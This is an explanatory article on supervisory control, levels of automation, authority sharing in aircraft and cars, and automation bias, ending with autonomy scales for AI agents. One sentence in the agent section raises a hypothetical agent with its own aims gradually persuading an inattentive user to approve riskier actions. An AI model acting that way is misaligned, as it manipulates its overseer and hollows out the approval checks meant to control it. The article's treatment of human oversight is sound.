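# Supervisory control and human-in-the-loop design: who supervises whom when a person and an algorithm interact repeatedly

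## What is supervisory control, and what does a supervisor do?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person gives a computer occasional instructions and monitors the results, while the computer continuously runs a machine or process. For example, a pilot sets a new altitude on the autopilot, or a chemical plant operator changes a target temperature and leaves the valves to the control system. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment fit together. Its main author is Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed it with colleagues from the 1960s onward for robot arms, submersibles, aircraft and power stations. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) applied it to software that recommends films, music or products, and asked who supervises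 whom when a person and an algorithm repeatedly respond to each other.

### The definition

Sheridan's 1992 definition, which Rakova and Chowdhury quote, describes supervisory control as one or more people "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The computer closes a control loop through effectors, such as motors, grippers or valves, that act on the task.

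A thermostat closes a control loop by measuring the temperature of a room, comparing it with the setting, switching the heating on or off, and measuring again. The householder sets it to 20 degrees and leaves. If she read a thermometer and worked the switch herself, she would be closing the loop, and the arrangement would be manual control.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, distinguishes a strict sense of "supervisory control" from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn a short command into many detailed actions, or a mass of data into a readable display, and need not check the results. The supervisor may not be able to tell the difference, since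 she sees and acts only through the computer. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who notices a late passenger and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. A manager gives general directives, which the staff understand and turn into detailed actions, and the staff then summarise what happened for the manager. How involved the manager must be depends on how intelligent the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy replace the staff in this analogy with a computer. Like a manager, the supervisor of a complex system cannot follow everything that happens in it. A good system must therefore give her only the information she needs for a particular decision, alert her to failures, and show the likely results of the alternatives.

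### Why the idea began with remote arms

Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces the first machines of this family to Argonne National Laboratory around 1945. Raymond Goertz built mechanical linkages there, without computers, that let an operator outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it. The operator moved a master handle, and an arm in the cell copied the movement. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages' cables and tapes, and closed-circuit television replaced the cell window, so the operator could sit at any distance from the arm.

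A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator on earth who moves an arm there sees it start moving only after that delay. People normally reach for things by watching their hand and continuously adjusting its movement. With a delay, the operator may be correcting an error that no longer exists. If she keeps pushing until the picture shows the arm at its target, the arm overshoots by 2.6 seconds of travel, and her correction then overshoots in the other direction. Relaying the arm's sense of touch to her hand makes control harder still. Sheridan explains that a continuous force that arrives late makes the whole process unstable.

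Operators cope by moving a little, stopping, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task under delay and reported that, in certain circumstances, measures of performance that do not depend on the delay suffice to predict how long the task will take. The move-and-wait habit suggests why. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay and the operator stops N times to wait out a delay of d seconds, the total is roughly

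T = T₀ + N × d.

A hypothetical 20-second job with 15 pauses of 2.6 seconds each at lunar distance would take 20 + 15 × 2.6 = 59 seconds, about three times as long. In *Superman*, an MIT report on undersea manipulators, Brooks and Sheridan cite experiments on space manipulation in which a delay made tasks take at least four times as long.

An undersea vehicle without a cable has the same problem because it has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1,600 metres per second in water. By Brooks and Sheridan's figures, a command to a vehicle 1,600 metres down takes one second to arrive, and the start of a picture takes another second to return. The rest of even a coarse picture takes two more seconds because an acoustic channel carries so little data. The operator therefore waits four seconds to see the result of each command. A cable avoids the wait, but a long one is heavy and drags on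 the vehicle.

*Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) sets out design concepts for working around the delay in remote control. A magazine article from the same year (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) describes the solution as a computer-controlled unit at the far end that can make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. The fast loop of sensing and correcting then runs beside the arm with negligible delay, and only instructions and summaries travel between the two ends. For example, the instruction "Close the grip until the force reaches this level" is sent once, whereas an operator closing the grip by remote control would have to check the result after every small squeeze.

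Delay was the original reason for supervisory control, but not the only one. A robot arm about to drop something may need to react faster than any distant operator can. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found that supervisory control had an advantage both with a three-second delay and with no delay.

### The five functions, worked through on a valve

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. She plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the automatic execution, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. The number of steps is a convention, and Sheridan's *Automation*, a short essay on the field, lists six by adding the diagnosis of problems as a separate function.

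Suppose an undersea pipe leaks and the operator of an unmanned vehicle has to close a valve with the vehicle's arm. Brooks and Sheridan give a short program that their experimental arm, SUPERMAN, could use to open a valve. The same program with the turn reversed would close one.

Before the arm moves, the operator decides that shutting this valve is the right remedy, in what order to proceed, and what will count as "closed". SUPERMAN's computer could measure forces but could not recognise a closed valve, so the operator had to define "closed" by a sign the computer could detect, in this case strong resistance at the wrist of the arm.

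Next she teaches the computer to turn the valve. She places the hand on the valve and presses a button to record the position, sets the grip strength, turns the hand 180 degrees and records that position too. Then she adds a rule for when to stop. If the resistance during the turn went above 20 on the system's scale, the valve has reached its stop, so the computer releases the grip and displays a message. Otherwise, it releases the grip, returns the hand to the starting position and turns the valve again. She also marks the positions as relative, so the computer recalculates them from wherever the hand is when the program starts. The same program then works for valves at any angle, as long as she first brings the hand to the valve herself.

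While the program runs, she monitors it through the camera and the messages on her screen, and makes small adjustments. She needs to keep watching because a seized spindle can resist as firmly as one that has reached its stop, and the program will report a closed valve in both cases. If she expected eight half turns and has counted two, she should doubt the message.

To intervene, she presses a stop button or pulls on the master arm. By then, the master arm in her hand and the working arm underwater are in different positions. SUPERMAN removed this mismatch gradually, because a sudden correction would have disturbed the operator more than the mismatch did. With the arm under manual control, she works the spindle loose, raises the threshold in the rule, and restarts the program.

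Learning happens after the dive. She now knows the valves on this pipeline stick, so next time she will plan to loosen the spindle first, and she saves the improved program.

The five functions form loops of different lengths. The shortest, in Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, is within monitoring, where the supervisor watches and adjusts almost at once. A somewhat longer loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the operator frees the valve and corrects the rule. The longest runs from learning back to planning and may take days or a whole career to complete.

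Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with manual control, with no time delay. With a single camera view, supervisory control of the valve task was faster than every form of manual control they tried; with two views, it was faster than only the more awkward ones. It reduced errors with either one view or two. But the valve figures come from one subject, who did the task five times under each condition. The investigators also calculated the supervisory times by adding the computer's running time to the time the subject took to find the valve by hand, which leaves out the time spent teaching. The results are fair evidence that the scheme could work on a real arm, but weak evidence of a general advantage.

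### Where the person stands

*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a range of designs for robots under remote human control, from direct manual control to supervisory control. Under direct manual control, the person's movements drive the machine without automated help. Under supervisory control, the person and the machine exchange high-level commands and reports, and the machine needs considerable intelligence of its own. Full automation falls outside this range because nobody instructs or corrects the machine while it works. It suits tasks that designers can predict completely. Sheridan's usual argument for keeping a supervisor is that engineers automate what they understand and hope the person will handle the rest. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer might share the work and proposed a ten-level scale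 of automation, from fully manual work to full automation.

A person and a computer can also split a single function. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that in a nuclear power plant, electronic safeguards respond to extreme faults before anyone has to act, while the operators take the follow-up steps and handle milder failures entirely themselves. One supervisor may oversee many machines, so Sheridan's designs have one computer that interacts with the person and several simpler ones that each run a task.

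Another vocabulary, common in debates about autonomous weapons, describes the person as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the process stops and waits for her, as it would if the arm needed her approval before each half turn. She is on the loop if the arm turns the valve unless she stops it. She is out of the loop if the arm acts and she cannot prevent it. These phrases fit Sheridan's scheme only roughly, because his supervisor occupies several positions at once. She is on the loop that turns the valve and in the larger loop that decides which valves to turn. Rakova and Chowdhury use "human in the loop" in a broader sense that covers any automated process that depends on a person at some point, whether for supervision, exceptions or maintenance.

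Control engineers use "supervisory control theory" to mean a different subject, founded by Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham in the 1980s, in which the supervisor is a program and no person need be present. The theory describes a plant as a system that moves between states through discrete events, such as a machine starting, a part arriving or a motor failing. The supervisor can disable controllable events, such as a start, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a failure. A specification defines which sequences of events are acceptable, and after each event the supervisor disables any controllable events that would lead outside it. For example, if a shelf between two machines holds only one part, the supervisor disables the first machine's start while the shelf is full, because it cannot stop that machine from finishing a part once it has started. A supervisor can enforce a specification exactly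 only if no uncontrollable event can carry the plant from an acceptable sequence to an unacceptable one. Formally, this condition is KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where K is the set of acceptable sequences (including all their beginnings), Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and L is the set of sequences that the plant can produce. Such a supervisor only disables events and does nothing that corresponds to planning or learning in Sheridan's sense.

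### Algorithms that learn

SUPERMAN's operator wrote down every step that the arm took. A learning algorithm instead takes in data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program to improve a chosen score, and nobody writes out the resulting behaviour line by line. That score is the algorithm's objective, the quantity that its builders want it to increase or reduce. The idea is old in control engineering. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that formal design methods require an "objective function", which rates a performance numerically based on its errors and the time and energy it uses. They add that such precision is not possible in practice for supervisory systems.

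A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user and updates its choices from the user's responses. Rakova and Chowdhury describe its purpose as offering items in which the user is ultimately interested. The software cannot observe those interests directly, so it relies on clicks, ratings and abandoned videos, which Rakova and Chowdhury treat as an imperfect measure of what the user prefers.

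An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. An agent asked to fix a bug in a computer program may read the files, change a few lines, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. It closes its own loop, much as Sheridan's strict definition requires, though its instruction may be a single sentence in ordinary English.

A process has a feedback loop when its output returns to it as input. A thermostat's loop counteracts changes in temperature. Other loops amplify their input. For example, when a user clicks on a cooking video, a recommender system shows more cooking videos, and the user then clicks on more of them, partly because the system now shows fewer videos about anything else.

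### The assumption about goals

The classical theory assumes that the goal comes from the human side. The block diagrams in Sheridan's (1984) *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* show "objectives" as an input from outside the system. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, goals pass down from the top of the hierarchy, and a supervisory system can never be completely closed because the person must remain able to set subgoals.

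In the same 1984 paper, Sheridan counts working out what one wants among the supervisor's mental tasks, and describes work on a computer technique for studying how people balance several objectives. In all of this, the machine helps to clarify or fulfill the supervisor's wishes but has no part in producing them. That is a safe assumption for the undersea arm, since an operator does not come to care more about closed valves because the arm has closed one. It may not hold for a recommender system. In the model that Rakova and Chowdhury adopt, the items on the screen at one moment may change what the user is interested in at the next, and they find that under this model either party could be the supervisor.

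## How can authority be divided between a person and a machine?

Which party supervises the other depends partly on authority, meaning whose decision stands when they disagree and what happens when the person does not respond. Engineers began with the simpler question of which party does each job better. A 1951 list edited by Paul Fitts credited people with judgement, improvisation and pattern recognition, and machines with speed, force and routine repetition. Alongside this list, Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two cruder rules. Under the first, engineers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Under the second, they give each job to whichever party costs less.

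All of these rules divide the work permanently, which suits few real systems. Airline pilots usually control both course and altitude during take-off. They may give altitude to the automation in the climb, hand over both in the cruise, and take one back for the descent. If a designer had to assign each task permanently to the pilot or the automation, there would be four possible designs, and Inagaki points out that none is practical.

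### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale grades authority rather than skill. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The right-hand column adds what happens if the person does not respond.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
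| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The computer acts |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer acts |
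| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the machine does when the person does not respond. Suppose a program proposes to delete 400 old files. At level 5, it shows the user the list and waits for her approval. At level 6, it shows the same list but deletes the files after sixty seconds unless she objects. A user at her desk can stop the deletion at either level, but one who has gone to lunch loses her files only at level 6. The choice between the levels therefore matters only when people are absent, slow or undecided, and the designer has to decide whether failing to take a needed action would be worse than taking a mistaken one.

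In Inagaki's reading, the person keeps final authority only up to level 5. The upper half of the scale therefore conflicts with "human-centred automation", a principle from aviation that the human operator must always have final authority.

### Four stages, four levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, because a single number would poorly describe a machine that gathers information by itself but chooses nothing.

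Air traffic control shows how the level of automation can vary between the stages of a task. Inagaki reports the conclusions of a US National Research Council committee that debated how far to automate a new civil system. The committee concluded that information acquisition and analysis could both be highly automated, as acquisition already was with radar and weather sensors. Apart from some decision aids then in development, it wanted decisions left to human controllers, and it wanted automation kept low for high-risk choices in particular. Pilots carry out the decisions and pass most of that work to the autopilot, so automation at this last stage is fairly high. Averaging the levels across the four stages would hide how little automation the committee wanted in decision-making.

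Automating the early stages can still limit what a person knows when making a decision. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once, but on some aircraft the fire bell stays silent until the plane has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since the point where the pilots commit to flying. The designers judged that sounding the bell earlier would do more harm than good. The pilots still choose how to respond, but the designers decided in advance when the alarm would sound.

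### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control of a task, where a person and a computer work on it at the same time, from trading control, where they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. A lane-keeping system that adds a light turning force to the steering wheel shares the steering with the driver, who feels the force and can push against it. The driver can also use adaptive cruise control at the same time, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It trades control of the speed, because the driver hands it over and later takes it back.

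The boundary between shared and traded control depends on what counts as one task. Inagaki says that a driver who steers while the computer manages the speed is sharing control, because together they perform the single function of driving. De Winter and colleagues treat steering and speed as separate tasks and call control of the speed traded. They also exclude warnings from shared control, because a warning leaves the whole action to the driver.

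A driver and a computer can share control by steering together, or trade it by taking turns. Supporters of sharing argue that a driver whose hands are on a moving wheel stays involved and can catch the computer's errors. However, a review by de Winter and Dodou found that sharing improved performance only slightly over ordinary driving. Three researchers who had debated the question in front of their students for ten years agreed that shared control works better in environments of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones. They relied on argument because few experiments have compared the two directly.

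Letting a person and a machine act at the same time is dangerous if the machine is set to do something different from what the person intends. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. He decided to land anyway and did not cancel the mode correctly. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot countered his push as it would a gust of wind, so he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

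### Who decides when control changes hands?

Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the system is running. The trigger may be an event, a measurement of the operator's workload, or a model's prediction that she will be overloaded. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, for example, has a manual mode, one that automates everything except the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond. However, in an experiment that passed a tracking task back and forth every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, Scallen, Hancock and Duley found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

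The human-centred approach is to let the operator decide when to switch control. William Rouse, who worked on the earliest adaptive systems, argued that an operator who badly needs help is probably too busy to ask for it, and that one with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without it. The laboratory results that Inagaki collects are mixed. In one experiment, people managed a secondary task more efficiently when they chose when to call on the automation. In others, leaving the choice to the computer worked better when workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people often failed to switch on the help they were supposed to use.

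Inagaki used a model of an engine failure on the runway to argue that the computer should sometimes decide. The crew should abandon the take-off if the engine fails below a certain speed, known as V1; otherwise they should continue and come back for an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, assess the situation, decide, and start to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and the pilot may misread it or hesitate. Inagaki calculated the expected loss, given an alert, for each way of assigning the decision. By this measure, the pilot should decide when the speed is well below V1, and the computer should decide when it is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

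The pilot could stay in charge throughout if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which calls for aborting the takeoff before V1 but continuing it after. Inagaki's model implies that this kind of change is necessary if the pilot is always to make the decision. But in experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

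Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a simpler version of the argument for cars. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can either warn her or brake by itself. Let d be the probability that it recognises the danger, m the probability that it correctly recognises that she is not braking, and r the probability that a warning makes her respond in time. Then

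P(a warning prevents the accident) = d × m × r

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = d × m.

With hypothetical values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 78% of accidents (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.8) and automatic braking prevents 97% (0.98 × 0.99). Since the third value, r, cannot exceed 1, automatic braking never does worse than a warning on this measure.

False alarms complicate the comparison. If the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability f, it warns or brakes needlessly equally often. A needless warning is irritating, however, while needless braking may cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, but their formulas include neither the harm nor how rare danger is. It is easy to add both. If a fraction p of the occasions on which the driver is not braking are dangerous, automatic braking is the better choice when

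p × d × (1 − r) × C > (1 − p) × f × H,

where C is the harm of an accident and H is the extra harm of a false braking compared with a false warning. If one occasion in 10,000 is dangerous and f is one in 1,000, the car brakes needlessly about 51 times for each additional accident it prevents. At a tenth of that false-alarm rate, the figure falls to about five. Whether the computer deserves the authority therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong when nothing is happening.

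Drivers also accept some uses of a machine's authority more readily than others. Inagaki and two colleagues used a simulator to test automatic braking and a system that blocked the steering when a driver began to change lanes into the path of a faster car. When drivers ignored warnings, both systems prevented more accidents than the warnings did. The drivers readily accepted the braking but had reservations about the blocked steering, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest stiffening the steering wheel instead, so that a determined driver can still override the computer.

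### Two cases from aviation

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is near. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki places TCAS at level 4 because it recommends one action, cannot move the aircraft itself, and lets pilots disregard advice they are sure is wrong.

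On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing cargo plane were converging at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system on the aircraft (TCAS) told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

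TCAS was the better authority here because the units on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The controller did not know what the units had advised. The scheme protects both aircraft only if both crews comply, and it failed because one crew followed the controller instead. International rules now direct pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller contradicts it. TCAS remains at level 4 because it still cannot fly the aircraft, yet its advisories take precedence over the controller's instructions. The ten levels do not cover that arrangement because they compare one person with one computer.

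Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft goes further. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it first warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if he pulls up hard, but takes control and flies the aircraft clear if he does not respond. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, and a system that only warns him or waits for his approval is then useless. Inagaki places automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 6. The US Air Force began fitting such a system to its F-16s in 2014.

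Even an alert crew may miss a necessary action. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow an aircraft and help it descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

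In both examples the pilot's intention is hardly in doubt, but automation can also act unasked and on poor evidence. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Its flight software relied on a single sensor. The designers did not think the software could fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it.

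### The case against levels

Researchers hoped that levels of automation could be used to predict how people would perform, as well as to describe machines. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and so improve their awareness and their ability to take over. If this held generally, a designer could make such predictions by looking up the level.

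Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the degree of automation has consistent effects in complex work. Onnasch and colleagues had found such effects in a combined analysis of 18 experiments, but only four of those used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators. As automation rose, performance of the main routine task fell in one study, improved in another and showed no effect in three. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, contrary to the usual worry that it declines. Five studies, one of them unpublished at the time, cannot establish that levels of automation have no effect, but their mixed results give designers of cockpits or control rooms little to rely on.

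Practitioners had reached a similar view. A US aviation working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had written policies based on fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit on a single scale. When a speaker at a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014 asked whether anyone found the levels useful for designing automated drilling, nobody said they did.

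David Kaber, whose defence of the levels prompted the critique, concedes that results are inconsistent. By his critics' account, he replies that the levels are convenient, that designers have nothing better, and that finer-grained models would predict more. He also points to the car industry, which adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is not evidence for a theory, and that the industry's scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Their objection is strong against the levels as a theory of human performance, but it doesn't affect the distinction between a machine that waits for approval and one that acts without it.

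Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels of automation treat a task as something to hand over whole, when people and machines depend on each other throughout. A robot that can walk to a door unaided still needs someone to tell it which door, and that person needs to know if it gets stuck. They propose that designers work out, for each part of a task, what the person and the machine must each be able to see, predict and redirect in the other's work. In their view, giving a machine more autonomy may require more coordination. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome the idea of teamwork between people and machines, but warn that focusing on it alone would narrow design just as the levels did.

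Shneiderman rejects the comparison with teammates and regards computers as tools. He objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, so he treats the two as separate dimensions. A clock involves little of either. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, while an airbag involves the reverse, because nobody has time to approve its deployment. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels of automation more seriously than he expected.

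The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because Shneiderman rates how much a person can accomplish with a whole device, whereas Sheridan and Verplank grade a single decision. The surgeon may gain control overall from a robot that filters out the tremor in her hand, even though it makes each correction without her approval.

### Levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, return to a single scale but name its levels after the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

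| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the research, and asks the agent for summaries or searches |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and drafts, and can pause the agent but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms certain actions |
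| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, and can only switch the agent off |

Holding the agent constant supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developers make it wait for the user, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. Their proposed test starts the agent without any help, adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns the level at which that happens. But a more capable agent will tend to need less help, so the test partly measures the capability they wanted to set aside.

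*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses this scale and traces its ancestry to Sheridan and Verplank. However, the same level name can refer to different parties in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes a scale on which the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person.

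Level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale combines both sides of Sheridan and Verplank's dividing line. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent waits for approval before taking those actions, as at level 5 of the older scale, and does everything else without asking. The protection depends on whether the list covers the actions that matter and whether the user considers each request before agreeing to it. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving requests automatically, and how to stop an agent with its own aims from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

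## How well do people supervise automation that rarely fails?

A person who can veto a machine has to notice when to do so, and may then have to do the machine's work herself. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both tasks harder, and that better automation may make them harder still. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants, where operators oversee continuous work such as refining or power generation. Much of the later research on monitoring starts from her five-page paper.

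### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Her job is now to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with very few actions, and the output rises smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the timing and size of each adjustment. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a novice. If the output starts to swing, she will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own action. She also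 takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the process needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would have no chance to acquire those skills. Operators must know the plant's current state too. Manual operators used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a monitor who has to act at once makes her first decisions on very little information.

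Bainbridge considered monitoring automation close to impossible. Drawing on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Having the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

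Even an operator who never tired could not check in real time that the computer was following its rules correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than she does and to take more into account. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers thought her judgement too poor to make the decisions, it is not clear why they should trust her to assess them.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust by lowering the left wing, which concealed the growing problem from the crew. When they disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell steeply.

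Operators get little practice at intervening when automation rarely fails. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators help, but operators can use them to rehearse only faults that somebody has foreseen.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's research and ran no experiment for the paper. Her claims about monitoring, taking over and losing skills are separate, and some have stronger evidence than others.

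### Failing to notice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people monitored automation in a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

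After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those monitoring one with variable reliability. The researchers called this effect complacency. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reports average detection rates of 33% for the constant-reliability group and 82% for the variable-reliability group.

A routine whose reliability never changes seems to be enough to make people careless. The constant condition included one that was unreliable throughout, so the experiment does not show that high reliability alone has this effect. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whichever routine they had, which suggests that people neglect monitoring partly because other work competes for their attention. A simple half-hour limit on attention would not easily explain the result,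 although malfunctions were far more frequent in the simulation than in a well-run plant.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its silence, despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not announce it, and errors of commission, in which she follows a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. They asked 80 students to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button at certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

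The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for wrong instructions come from subtraction.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
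| Aid gave correct advice (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated this disparity as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped on many more events than it harmed. If the gain on each ordinary event and the loss on each failure had stayed the same, the aid would have been worthwhile until it failed on about 20% of events. That calculation counts all events equally, which would be wrong for a cockpit, where missing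 one engine fire can matter more than making many radio calls on time.

On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. They seem to have used its prompts instead of checking the gauges, even though they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. In a simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who responded to a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would need more than such a message to shut down an engine.

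Some of this inattention is a reasonable response to reliable automation rather than laziness. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, and that a program marks nine of those ten along with 99 healthy scans. Of the 892 scans it leaves unmarked, only one shows a tumour. A radiologist has reason to look less closely at unmarked scans, because the chance of a tumour in them is about 0.1%, compared with 1% across all scans. But she is also likely to miss the one tumour that the program missed. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" lumps together errors with different causes. Employers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of those causes.

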